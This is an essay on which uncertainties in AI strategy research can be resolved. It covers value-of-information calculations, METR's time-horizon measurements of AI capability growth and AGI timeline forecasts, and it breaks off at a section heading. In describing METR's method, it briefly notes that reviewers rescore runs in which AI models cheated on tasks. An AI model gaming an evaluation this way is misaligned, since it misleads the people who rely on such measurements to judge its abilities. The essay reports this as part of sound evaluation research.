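# Which uncertainties in AI strategy research can resolve, and which it cannot

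## Kinds of uncertainty and what information is worth

AI strategy research studies what decision-makers, mainly developers, governments and funders, should do as artificial intelligence grows more capable. They choose how fast to build, what to regulate and which dangers to spend money on. The field borrows from economics, security studies, forecasting, machine learning and moral philosophy. Much of its work is an attempt to reduce uncertainty before someone has to choose.

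Eight questions recur in arguments about AI strategy: how fast AI capabilities are growing, when AI will match humans across most work, whether progress will be gradual or sudden, whether AI helps untrained people make biological weapons, whether near-term evidence can settle how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, whether slowing development would make things better or worse, whether reducing the risk of catastrophe is good for the far future, and how much risk is worth taking. They are uncertain in different ways. A laboratory trial can provide direct evidence on the weapons question, but no trial could establish how much risk a society ought to accept. People who treat all eight alike tend either to fund studies whose results could not change any decision or to give up on questions that a modest study would have settled.

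### Chance, missing knowledge and deep uncertainty

Risk analysts usually start by dividing uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatory uncertainty comes from what the model in use treats as chance in the process itself, such as how a fair coin will land. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, and more evidence or analysis could reduce it. For example, if we don't know whether a coin is fair, a few hundred tosses would remove most of the doubt.

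A single question often involves both kinds of uncertainty, lack of knowledge and chance. *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (National Academies, 2023) gives the example of a detector that sometimes gives false alarms. Engineers may not know how often it does so, but they can find out by testing. Even if they know the exact rate, whether it gives a false alarm tonight is still a matter of chance.

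The distinction may not matter for a single event, as *The use of multiple models within an organisation* (2020) notes of one coin toss, but it matters when events repeat. Suppose one coin is fair and another has either two heads or two tails, but nobody has checked which. The next toss of either coin has a one-half probability of heads. The probability of ten heads in a row, however, is about one in a thousand for the fair coin and one half for the other. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, an engineering paper on reliability, warn that a gap in knowledge makes events that look independent depend on each other. For example, if the designers of a hundred bridges all relied on the same overestimate of the strength of steel, all the bridges would be weaker than intended.

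Deep uncertainty is a state in which the parties do not know or cannot agree on the model, the probabilities or the values to use. This is close to the definition in RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*. A family thinking of emigrating faces deep uncertainty if the parents have different theories of how the children would cope, cannot estimate the odds that the new job will last, and disagree about how much it matters to live near the grandparents. The Institute of Medicine's *Environmental Decisions in the Face of Uncertainty* (2013) lists deep uncertainty as a third category beside aleatory and epistemic uncertainty. Some analysts instead treat it as the part of epistemic uncertainty for which no agreement on numbers is in sight. That narrower usage leaves out disagreements over values, such as the one about the grandparents, which more knowledge need not resolve.

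### Where the line falls depends on the model

The conventional account treats the boundary between chance and ignorance as a fact about the world. *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (Kutej and Rass, 2026), a review that began from about 370 publications, says that aleatory uncertainty is objective and persists under complete information, while epistemic uncertainty depends on the analyst and can be reduced with better data. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen instead call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it, by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory if the modeller does not.

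The definitions can classify the same uncertainty differently, as they do with rain. A forecaster who has only a calendar can say that it rains on, say, four April days in ten, and for that forecaster tomorrow's rain is chance. With a barometer and satellite pictures, the same forecaster can find out a good part of what had been chance. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) explain more generally in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that describing each case by more features lowers the aleatory part and raises the epistemic part, because a richer model is harder to fit and needs more data. Even when everyone agrees that a process is random, people describe the randomness from limited knowledge. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* gives the example of wind. Engineers treat gusts on a building as random, but they take the statistics of those gusts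 from historical records, which could always be longer.

Machine-learning researchers ran into the same trouble when they tried to define "aleatoric" and "epistemic" with formulas. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, a 2025 blog post for the machine-learning conference ICLR, collects the results. In one case, which is in effect the unexamined coin, a learning system has narrowed the possibilities to two models, one in which the outcome is certainly yes and one in which it is certainly no. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it means how much the remaining models disagree, but close to its minimum if it means how many models remain. Both definitions are in use and have careful defenders.

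The post also reports a test by Mucsányi and colleagues of twelve methods that split a model's total uncertainty into an aleatory and an epistemic part. In all twelve, the rank correlation between the two parts was between 0.8 and 0.999, so the methods were in practice measuring nearly the same thing twice. That finding concerns particular estimators and would not by itself invalidate the distinction. The post's chatbot example challenges the distinction itself. If a user asks a vague question, no amount of training would let the system pin down the answer from those words alone, so the uncertainty looks aleatory. But the system can ask a follow-up question, which means the uncertainty was reducible all along. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen had made the same argument about engineers who collect evidence in stages. The uncertainty counts as epistemic until the engineers decide to stop collecting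 evidence, and as aleatory from then on. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) traces the confusion to the use of two terms for more than two distinct quantities.

This does not make the labels arbitrary for practical purposes, because a modeller can choose what to call chance but not how much time and money a better model would take. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen keep the labels because, within a given model, the labels show which uncertainties could be reduced. TU Delft's *Uncertainty Classification*, a page of an engineering textbook, gives the example of a river's width. More measurements would reduce the uncertainty, but each takes time and money, and at some point it is better to put a probability distribution on the width and get on with the design. So when someone describes a question about AI as inherently uncertain, it is useful to ask which model they have in mind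 and what it would take to build a better one.

### Resolvable, radical, and out of reach today

In *Radical Uncertainty*, Kay and King (2020) distinguish resolvable from radical uncertainty because they are concerned with decisions where probabilities give false comfort. Uncertainty is resolvable if one can remove it by looking something up, such as the capital of Pennsylvania, or represent it by a known probability distribution, such as that of a roulette wheel. All other uncertainty is radical, and about it "we simply do not know". Often people cannot even list the kinds of thing that might happen. Kay later applied the idea to Covid-19 in *radical uncertainty*, a policy brief for SUERF, a European finance forum. He argued that a global pandemic fell in the wide range between events nobody could imagine and rare draws from a known distribution.

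The capital of Pennsylvania and the spin of a roulette wheel both count as resolvable uncertainties, although research can settle the question about Pennsylvania completely and cannot help predict the spin. Vis and van der Veen (2025) object to this grouping in *Uncertainty and political elites' behavior* and replace the single scale with a grid. They score epistemic uncertainty (how well people can understand the situation) and aleatory uncertainty (how well they can predict the outcomes) separately, each as low, medium or high. A high score on either makes a phenomenon radically uncertain, low scores on both leave little or no uncertainty, and the other three combinations are resolvable. Most of their examples come from the pandemic in the United Kingdom.

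| | Epistemic: low | Epistemic: medium | Epistemic: high |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Aleatory: high** | Covid-19 while new variants threatened (radical) | The first wave (radical) | Covid-19 in January and February 2020 (radical) |
| **Aleatory: medium** | Covid-19 after widespread vaccination (resolvable) | Spread by children, as understood in October 2020 (resolvable) | Spread by children, as understood in April 2020 (radical) |
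| **Aleatory: low** | Tomorrow's sunrise (little or none) | The cause of the 14th-century plague, while doctors were working on it (resolvable) | The fate of the crew of the *Mary Celeste* (radical) |

Epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge rather than chance, cannot always be reduced. Sailors found the ship *Mary Celeste* abandoned in 1872, and although what happened to her crew is a settled fact, nobody can find it out. Vis and van der Veen write that all missing knowledge is recoverable in principle, but recovering it takes time, and if the situation changes faster than people can study it, they never catch up. They make the same point about climate change. Future scientists will probably know the precise effects of rising temperatures far better than today's do, but a minister who has to decide this year cannot use that knowledge.

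The grid's levels shade into one another and depend on judgement, as its designers admit. The grid also follows Kay and King in calling moderate, well-described chance resolvable. Deciding what to study requires a stricter definition. A question is resolvable in this stricter sense if feasible research could answer it well enough to guide a choice, and uncertainty is irreducible if no feasible research would shrink it that much. Many engineers use "irreducible" as another name for aleatory, but the two differ. Chance in the detector is aleatory, but a good estimate of its false-alarm rate may be all that a commander needs. The uncertainty about the *Mary Celeste* is irreducible even though it is epistemic.

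### Five sorts of question

The decision deadline is the date after which an answer can no longer change the choice it was sought for. Together with the distinctions above, it divides questions into five sorts, all of which can arise within one decision. *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (2025) uses a levee to illustrate the two classical kinds of uncertainty. The highest future water level is aleatory, and the levee's capacity to withstand a given level is epistemic. A town council that must vote this year on building a levee also faces other sorts of question.

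| Sort of question | In the case of the levee | What research can do before the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable in time | How strong is the ground along the planned line? | Drill, and find out |
| Answerable too late | Are extreme floods becoming more frequent than the old records suggest? | Begin taking readings that will be conclusive in thirty years |
| Answered only by the event | Will a flood overtop the levee in its first decade? | Estimate the odds |
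| Perhaps not answerable | Will people in the region be better off in five centuries because the town stayed where it was? | Nobody knows which study would help |
| A question of value | How much should the town spend to save one life? | Clarify the options; the facts do not choose |

Philosophers discuss the uncertainty in the fourth row as complex cluelessness and unawareness. Complex cluelessness means having reasons on both sides about an act's long-run effects and no principled way to weigh them. Unawareness means not having conceived of some possible outcomes, or having conceived of them only in crude outline. The row includes the word "perhaps" because calling a question unanswerable is a forecast about research, and that forecast could be wrong.

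The kind of uncertainty a question poses depends on the decision it informs, so it can change from one decision to the next. SAGE, the group of scientists that advised the British government during the pandemic, recorded on 4 February 2020 that almost nothing was known about Covid-19 in children. A week later it had clinical reports that the disease might be milder in them. By 4 November it had high confidence that children were much less susceptible to severe disease. That answer came too late for decisions about schools in the spring but in time for those in the winter.

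It therefore helps to ask the same four questions about each of the eight cases in AI strategy: what would settle it, what research found, when the answer came relative to the decisions that depended on it, and what the answer changed. Research plans tend to cover only the first two. Yet a sound finding does not improve a decision if it arrives too late or if everybody would have done the same thing without it, however much it adds to knowledge.

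### What an answer is worth

Decision theory gives the fourth question an exact form. The value of information is how much better one expects to choose after learning something than before. Write *a* for the available actions, *X* for the thing a study could reveal, *Y* for everything else that is unknown, and *U* for how good the result is. Someone who must choose now picks the action with the best average result:

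$$V_0 = \max_a \, \mathbb{E}\,[\,U(a, X, Y)\,]$$

Someone who could learn everything first would choose the best action in each possible state of the world, and only then take the average. The difference is the value of perfect information:

$$VPI = \mathbb{E}\,[\,\max_a U(a, X, Y)\,] - V_0$$

Real studies reveal only part. The value of partial information comes from choosing the best action for each possible finding about *X*, while still averaging over *Y*:

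$$VOI(X) = \mathbb{E}_X\,[\,\max_a \mathbb{E}_Y\,[\,U(a, X, Y) \mid X\,]\,] - V_0$$

The levee fits the last formula. The strength of the ground is *X* because drilling can reveal it, and next winter's flood is *Y* because nothing can. For cases like this, *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* recommends averaging over the aleatory quantities first, then asking how the result depends on the epistemic ones.

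None of these values can be negative for a single decision-maker who gets the information free and in time, because the decision-maker can always ignore it. They are zero when no possible finding would change the decision.

In an invented example, an action is worth *S* × *M* minus 10 for the resources it uses, and doing nothing is worth 0. *S* is the sign of the action's total effect, which is +1 (good) with probability 0.6 and −1 (bad) otherwise. *M* is the size of the effect, which is 100 or 20 with equal probability, independent of *S*. The average of *S* is 0.2 and the average of *M* is 60, so the expected value of acting now is 0.2 × 60 − 10 = 2, slightly better than doing nothing.

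Suppose researchers can measure *M* first. If it is 100, acting is worth 20 − 10 = 10. If it is 20, acting is worth 4 − 10 = −6, so it is better not to act, which is worth 0. The average over the two findings is 5, compared with 2 for acting without measuring, so learning *M* is worth 3.

Suppose they can learn *S* instead. If it is +1, acting is worth 60 − 10 = 50. If it is −1, they do nothing. The expected result is 0.6 × 50 = 30, so learning *S* is worth 30 − 2 = 28, more than nine times as much.

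Without the cost, learning *M* is worth nothing, because acting is worth 20 if the effect is large and 4 if it is small, so one acts in both cases. The range from 20 to 100 is as wide as before, and measuring it precisely would be a scientific achievement, but it would not change the choice. A higher cost changes the pattern again.

| Cost of acting | Worth of learning *M* alone | Worth of learning *S* alone | Worth of learning both |
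|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24 | 24 |
| 10 | 3 | 28 | 28 |
| 30 | 0 | 18 | 21 |

When acting costs 10, knowing the size *M* is worth something only to a person who does not know the sign *S*. When acting costs 30, measuring *M* is useless by itself but adds 3 once *S* is known. The value of a study therefore can't be determined from its subject alone, because it also depends on the cost of acting and on what else the chooser knows or is about to learn.

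Studies can also be wrong. A study that gives the right sign of *S* eight times in ten is worth 16.4 in the case with a cost of 10. One that is right only six times in ten, hardly better than a guess, is worth 4.8, still more than perfect knowledge of *M*. If this weaker study finds that *S* is negative, the chance that *S* is +1 drops from 0.6 to 0.5, so the researchers are less sure of the sign than when they began. But acting is no longer worth its cost, and they are right to hold back. The National Academies note that better information may increase uncertainty and may, by doing so, be critical to a better decision.

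If an answer about *S* might not arrive before the choice, and waiting for it does no harm, its value is 28 multiplied by the probability that it arrives in time. At a probability of about 11 percent, that value falls to 3, the same as a certain answer about *M*. Trying to learn the sign is therefore worth more than a sure measurement of the size only if the chance of an answer in time is above about 11 percent. At one in twenty, the measurement is worth more.

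This calculation assumes a probability of 0.6, but under deep uncertainty the parties do not agree on the probability. Suppose the probability that *S* is +1 could lie anywhere between 0.5 and 0.7. Acting now is then worth anything from −10 to +14, so the parties cannot agree whether to act. Learning *S* is worth between 21 and 29 across that range, so they can agree that it is worth learning, provided that somebody knows how to do so. If nobody does, they have to rely on plans that they can revise as events unfold.

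Disagreement about values enters the formula through *U*. With the same probabilities, someone who counts harm twice as heavily as an equal amount of good values acting now at −22 instead of 2. If both people knew *S* for certain, they would make the same choice, acting when it is +1 and refraining when it is −1. If they are uncertain about *S*, they may choose differently, and no measurement of *S* or *M* can settle which weighting is right.

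## How fast are AI capabilities growing?

Research has come closer to settling this question than any of the other seven. AI capability has no natural unit, and nobody can say whether 80 percent on a chemistry exam shows more capability than 40 percent on a law exam. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do without human help, measures tasks by how long they take people. By this measure, the length of software tasks that the best models can handle has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and faster than that in recent years. This is good evidence of growth, but it covers only software tasks, and METR's test has nearly run out of tasks hard enough to measure the best models.

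### From timed humans to a trend line

An AI model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled human needs for the task. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They combined two existing task collections, RE-Bench and HCAST, with 66 new short tasks. Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check whether the work is correct.

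METR first times people on the tasks, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses experts' estimates.

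METR then runs the AI model six times on each task through a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and passes the results back to it. Reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated and rescore them, so the result depends partly on what the reviewers count as cheating.

For each model, METR fits a logistic curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task. With length on a logarithmic scale, the curve is

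$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, *P* is the chance of success, and *β* is how sharply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *P* is one half, so *h* is the 50 percent horizon. Setting *P* to 0.8 gives the 80 percent horizon, *h*/4^(1/*β*), which is a quarter of the 50 percent horizon if *β* is 1.

Finally, METR plots the horizons of the leading models against their release dates, again on a logarithmic scale, and fits a straight line whose slope gives the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues also tried linear and hyperbolic curves, but the exponential fitted much better. METR rejects an S-shaped curve because it has seen no slowdown, and because small changes in the early data would move the predicted ceiling a lot.

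The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time the tasks take people, and agents usually finish them several times faster. A model with that horizon is expected to succeed at about half of two-hour tasks, but its chance of success varies from task to task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5, whose horizon METR first put at 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

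### Seven months, three months or four

Kwa and colleagues put the 50 percent horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes and the doubling time since 2019 at about seven months, and noted that growth might have sped up since 2024. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) gives doubling times of 212 days for the 50 percent horizon and 213 days for the 80 percent horizon. A user who needs higher reliability gets a much shorter horizon, but it has grown at nearly the same rate.

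In a January update, METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and remeasured 14 models. The doubling time depended heavily on the starting year. The last column below converts the doubling time into growth over twelve months.

| Models included | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite | Growth in a year at the new rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (old estimates for models before 2023) | 3.6-fold |
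| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

METR's old and new task suites both show faster growth in later years, so the acceleration is probably real. Its size is less certain, because changing the tasks alone changed the estimates for individual models. On the new suite, the estimated time horizon was 57 percent lower for one version of GPT-4, 35 percent lower for another, and 55 percent higher for GPT-5. Lower early estimates and higher late ones make the growth trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. The 95 percent intervals for the doubling time since 2023 also overlap, at 129 to 211 days on the old suite and 107 to 161 days on the new one.

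The January values for recent models were also somewhat too high. On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, which keeps the fitted curve from following noise too closely. The correction lowered recent horizons by up to 20 percent. The statistical uncertainty is much larger. METR's interval for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes around an estimate of 320. In May the UK government's AI Security Institute estimated that METR's 80 percent horizon was doubling every 4.2 months.

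The research institute Epoch AI combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which provides a partial check. Ramez Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, among the models METR has measured, each doubling of the 80 percent horizon went with a rise of about five points on the index. Epoch estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI found a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of the index, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). At five points per doubling, those rates imply that the horizon doubles every 4.3 or 3.7 months. The check is partial because the five-point figure comes from METR's measurements.

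Four months is therefore a better estimate of the recent pace than either seven or three.

### Running out of hard tasks

The best models could already do most of the new suite when METR published it. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the suite as "now nearly saturated". When METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it could estimate only that the 50 percent horizon was "at least 16 hours", with a 95 percent interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, citing the news site The Decoder, notes that only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. In May METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

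To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails. If the model solves nearly everything, the 50 percent point lies beyond the longest tasks, and its position depends on the assumed shape of the curve relating success rate to task length. Measured human times are also scarce for long tasks. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest.

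Adding longer tasks solves this only temporarily. If horizons double every four months, doubling the length of the longest tasks gains about four months, and timing humans on them becomes expensive. One attempt at a 160-hour task takes a professional about a month of full-time work, and METR needs several successful attempts to get a decent average. METR also has limited staff, and one evaluation takes at least a week or two. Its tracker listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a horizon.

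Other benchmarks have also saturated quickly. When Epoch launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, its hardest set of mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a corrected set of 43 problems, then solved the last one no AI had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated. A saturated test can still show that an older model is worse, but it cannot show how much better the next one is.

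In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) warned in April that METR's chart might soon be obsolete. METR published a revised version on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added more open-ended work and tasks that they estimate would take people far longer than the original ones. They found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review.

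### What a longer horizon does not establish

Exponential growth in task length need not mean exponential growth in ability. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that claims about the speed of progress need a scale on which each unit represents the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius represents the same amount of warming. He thinks no measure of AI capability has this property. Benchmark scores can show that one model is better than another, but not by how much.

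*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical re-analysis of METR's data covering 26 AI models, finds that longer tasks are generally harder for AI, but that difficulty hardly changes between about 2 and 30 minutes. A model could therefore go from a 2-minute to a 30-minute horizon, nearly four doublings, with only a small gain in ability. In METR's January table, GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of 60 minutes, so some of the growth between them may come from this flat stretch. This matters less to an employer who wants to know which work an AI can take over, because the employer cares about the length of the work itself.

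Reliability is a separate limit. Naam reads METR's 80 percent horizon for Claude Mythos Preview as 4 hours, about a quarter of the lower bound of its 50 percent horizon. That ratio corresponds to a *β* of about 1. If the same curve held up to 99 percent, a model with a 50 percent horizon of 16 hours would have a 99 percent horizon of less than ten minutes. Nobody has tested this extrapolation. METR does not publish 99 percent horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

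The most contested point is whether the trend carries over to ordinary work. METR's tasks are self-contained, and the people it times are more like new hires than experienced employees who know the project. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole work than when a program checked it. Naam compares the benchmark with data from inside AI companies. After adjusting OpenAI's figures for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, he estimates that its agents reach 80 percent success on real research tasks of about 16 minutes. For Google's agents, the figure is about nine minutes. The 80 percent horizons predicted from the models' scores on Epoch's index are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

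Some of that gap was expected, since an expert working in a familiar field may be up to ten times as fast as the people whose speed METR measures. This still leaves a factor of three or four unexplained. Naam also finds that OpenAI's real-work horizon at 80 percent grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

The same company's data look different at longer task lengths. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its agents' estimated success rate rose between March and October from 23 to 46 percent on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. The odds of success therefore rose 2.9-fold on the shorter tasks and 3.6-fold on the longer ones. If *β* is 1, the odds at a given task length are proportional to the horizon, so these figures imply that the horizon doubled roughly every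 four to five months, close to the benchmark trend.

Both readings can be right if agents became much better at long tasks without becoming dependable on short ones. In that case, benchmarks greatly overstate how much work people can hand over unchecked, but their growth rate is a fair guide to work that a person will check. OpenAI also warns that its researchers may have given agents different tasks as the models improved, so some of the change may come from the mix of work. The mix matters because agents succeeded at 79 percent of attempts to monitor training runs and 25 percent of attempts to write the code that runs finished models.

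Work that depends on judgement is even harder to measure. For its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5's evaluation designs "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. But Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish, partly because nobody can check the results automatically.

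### What people did with the answer

Forecasters made the most use of the trend. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, called METR's test the best available benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) extends the trend to tasks that take a working week, month or year, though it has to leave out every model with a horizon above 16 hours. Forecasts based on the trend can also be too low. In early 2026, a METR researcher made a forecast starting from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of about five hours, and the trend since 2019 implied a horizon of under 20 hours by the end of the year. Within a month, the researcher wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, the forecasts already felt much too conservative.

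Governments encountered the chart mainly through summaries of the evidence. Fox's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* describes it as a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, a synthesis of research on AI capabilities and risks. It is harder to name a decision that would have been different if the doubling time had been seven months instead of four. Over the two years that a law might take to pass, horizons would grow about elevenfold at the slower rate and 64-fold at the faster one. A legislature that plans to fix a capability threshold in the statute needs to know the rate before it votes, but one that would write an easily revised rule in either case gains nothing from knowing it.

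Developers need measurements of particular models, often within days. Before Claude Opus 5.5 was released in September 2026, METR had ten business days to test whether the model would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research. METR (2026) used five tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly. In November METR published a longer study of the same question, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It concluded that progress at Anthropic, as measured by well-specified tests, was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check this estimate as they can check METR's time horizons, for which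 the data are public.

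## When will AI match humans across most work?

Researchers have studied this question for a decade, using surveys, prediction websites, mathematical models and panels of skilled forecasters. Most of their forecasts, which people in the field call timelines, have moved earlier. In 2026 the median forecasts still ranged from about 2028 to 2050, although the forecasters all had access to the same data on time horizons.

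### What forecasters expect

Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has asked machine-learning researchers when AI will be able to do every task, unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents put the chance at 50 percent by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2059 in 2022, by 2047 in 2023 and by 2042 in December 2024, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site. The 2042 figure comes from 1,580 researchers, out of almost 20,000 invited. AI Impacts thinks the sample probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences where it looked for names. It released the results in September 2026, more than 18 months after the survey.

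The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate predictions. It defines artificial general intelligence as a commercial AI system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in April and May 2026 the median expert saw an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and 75 percent by 2065. The median superforecaster's date is 2047.

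The condition makes arrival seem sooner than the median expert's views imply. Someone who shared those views, an 80 percent chance that the condition holds and a 50 percent chance of arrival by 2050 if it does, would put only 0.8 × 0.5 = 40 percent on arrival by 2050 and would reach 50 percent in about 2057.

On Metaculus, a website that combines the predictions of many users, the median date for AGI fell from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. These figures come from *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), an April RAND report drafted mostly by large language models under the researchers' direction. According to the report, Metaculus users had put AGI only five years away in 2025, or about 2030, so the median seems to have since moved about three years later. Metaculus needs criteria that someone can check, and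 its bar for AGI is lower than that of many other definitions.

The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts both later and earlier. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who leads it, expected an intelligence explosion (very fast progress driven by AI that improves AI) in 2027, then moved his median to 2028 before *AI 2027* came out, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. In December 2025 the project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had, largely because the team now expected less help from AI in the years before. By April, according to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo had moved his median from late 2029 to mid 2028 for the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines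 Update* (2026) moved the team's dates slightly earlier again in August. The reference list of *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) includes a November update titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

Individual forecasters are also unsure. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, gives AI a 25 percent chance of being able to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, 50 percent by 2034 and 75 percent by 2045. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that, across all the questions put to the panel, the experts' own uncertainty and their disagreement with one another each made up about half of the variation, so getting them to agree would remove only about half of it.

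### Four uncertainties in one date

A forecast date combines uncertainty about what counts as matching humans, how much capability that takes, shocks such as a war or a chip shortage, and whether people will choose to slow down. Research can reduce some of these uncertainties a lot and others very little.

Agreeing on a definition takes almost no effort and removes some of the apparent disagreement. In October 2026 the publication Cybernews polled 103 researchers and defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22.3 percent said that AGI already exists. Someone could agree with them and still accept the Forecasting Research Institute's date of 2050, because the institute's threshold is much higher.

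Clear wording doesn't guarantee consistent answers, however. In its 2024 survey, AI Impacts also asked when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The 50 percent date was 2098, 56 years later than the date for every task. This makes little sense, since an AI that can do every task can also do every occupation made up of those tasks. Sarma and colleagues suggest that the question about occupations covers economic deployment as well as capability, but AI Impacts asked only whether the machines "could be built". AI Impacts says it is unclear why the gap is so large. Sarma and colleagues add that different ways of asking about the same definition can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years. The survey dates could therefore be off by a decade or more because of how the questions were asked.

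When AI will have the necessary capability is an epistemic question, and most of the research is about it. The main dispute is whether current methods will reach AGI with more computing power and data or whether new ones are needed. In the Cybernews poll, 52.4 percent thought a fundamental breakthrough was necessary and 19.4 percent thought current methods were enough. Some of those who thought a breakthrough was necessary still expected AGI soon. Two-thirds of all respondents said that AGI already existed or would arrive within five years, so at least 18 percent must have given both answers. Sarma and colleagues expect the best evidence to come from training runs that cost $10 billion or more, particularly from whether the resulting models can handle unfamiliar problems. Outside researchers can prepare tests for this, but companies must build the models first.

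Shocks such as wars and credit crises are largely random. Historians and economists can estimate how often they happen, but not whether one will happen in 2029. Suppose a serious disruption to the chip supply has a 3 percent chance of happening each year. The chance of at least one is then 11 percent over four years and 53 percent over 25 years, so shocks matter more to someone who expects AGI in 2050 than to someone who expects it in 2030. Some disruptions are easier to predict. Alexander expects a worldwide shortage of computing power in about 2028, and data on chip factories could support or undermine that forecast.

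People may also decide to slow down. In December 2026 Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #197* that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, had published a second essay on pacing AI development, and that OpenAI had proposed a measure of progress that could help companies pace it. One company acting alone would probably not change the date much. Kokotajlo asked about a hundred people, some 40 percent of them from leading AI companies, how far ahead a company would be when it automated its own research and how much of that lead it would give up for safety. According to Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026), the typical answer was that the company would have a three-month lead and give up a third of it, a delay of one month. A treaty might delay the date by years, but no study can determine the length of a pause that nobody has decided on yet.

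A government that could impose a pause partly controls when AGI arrives, so it needs to know when AGI would arrive under each policy it is considering. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasters answer such conditional questions. Forecasts can also influence policy choices. HotNews' *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026) notes that US Vice President JD Vance referred to *AI 2027* in an interview about the AI race with China.

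### The same trend, dates decades apart

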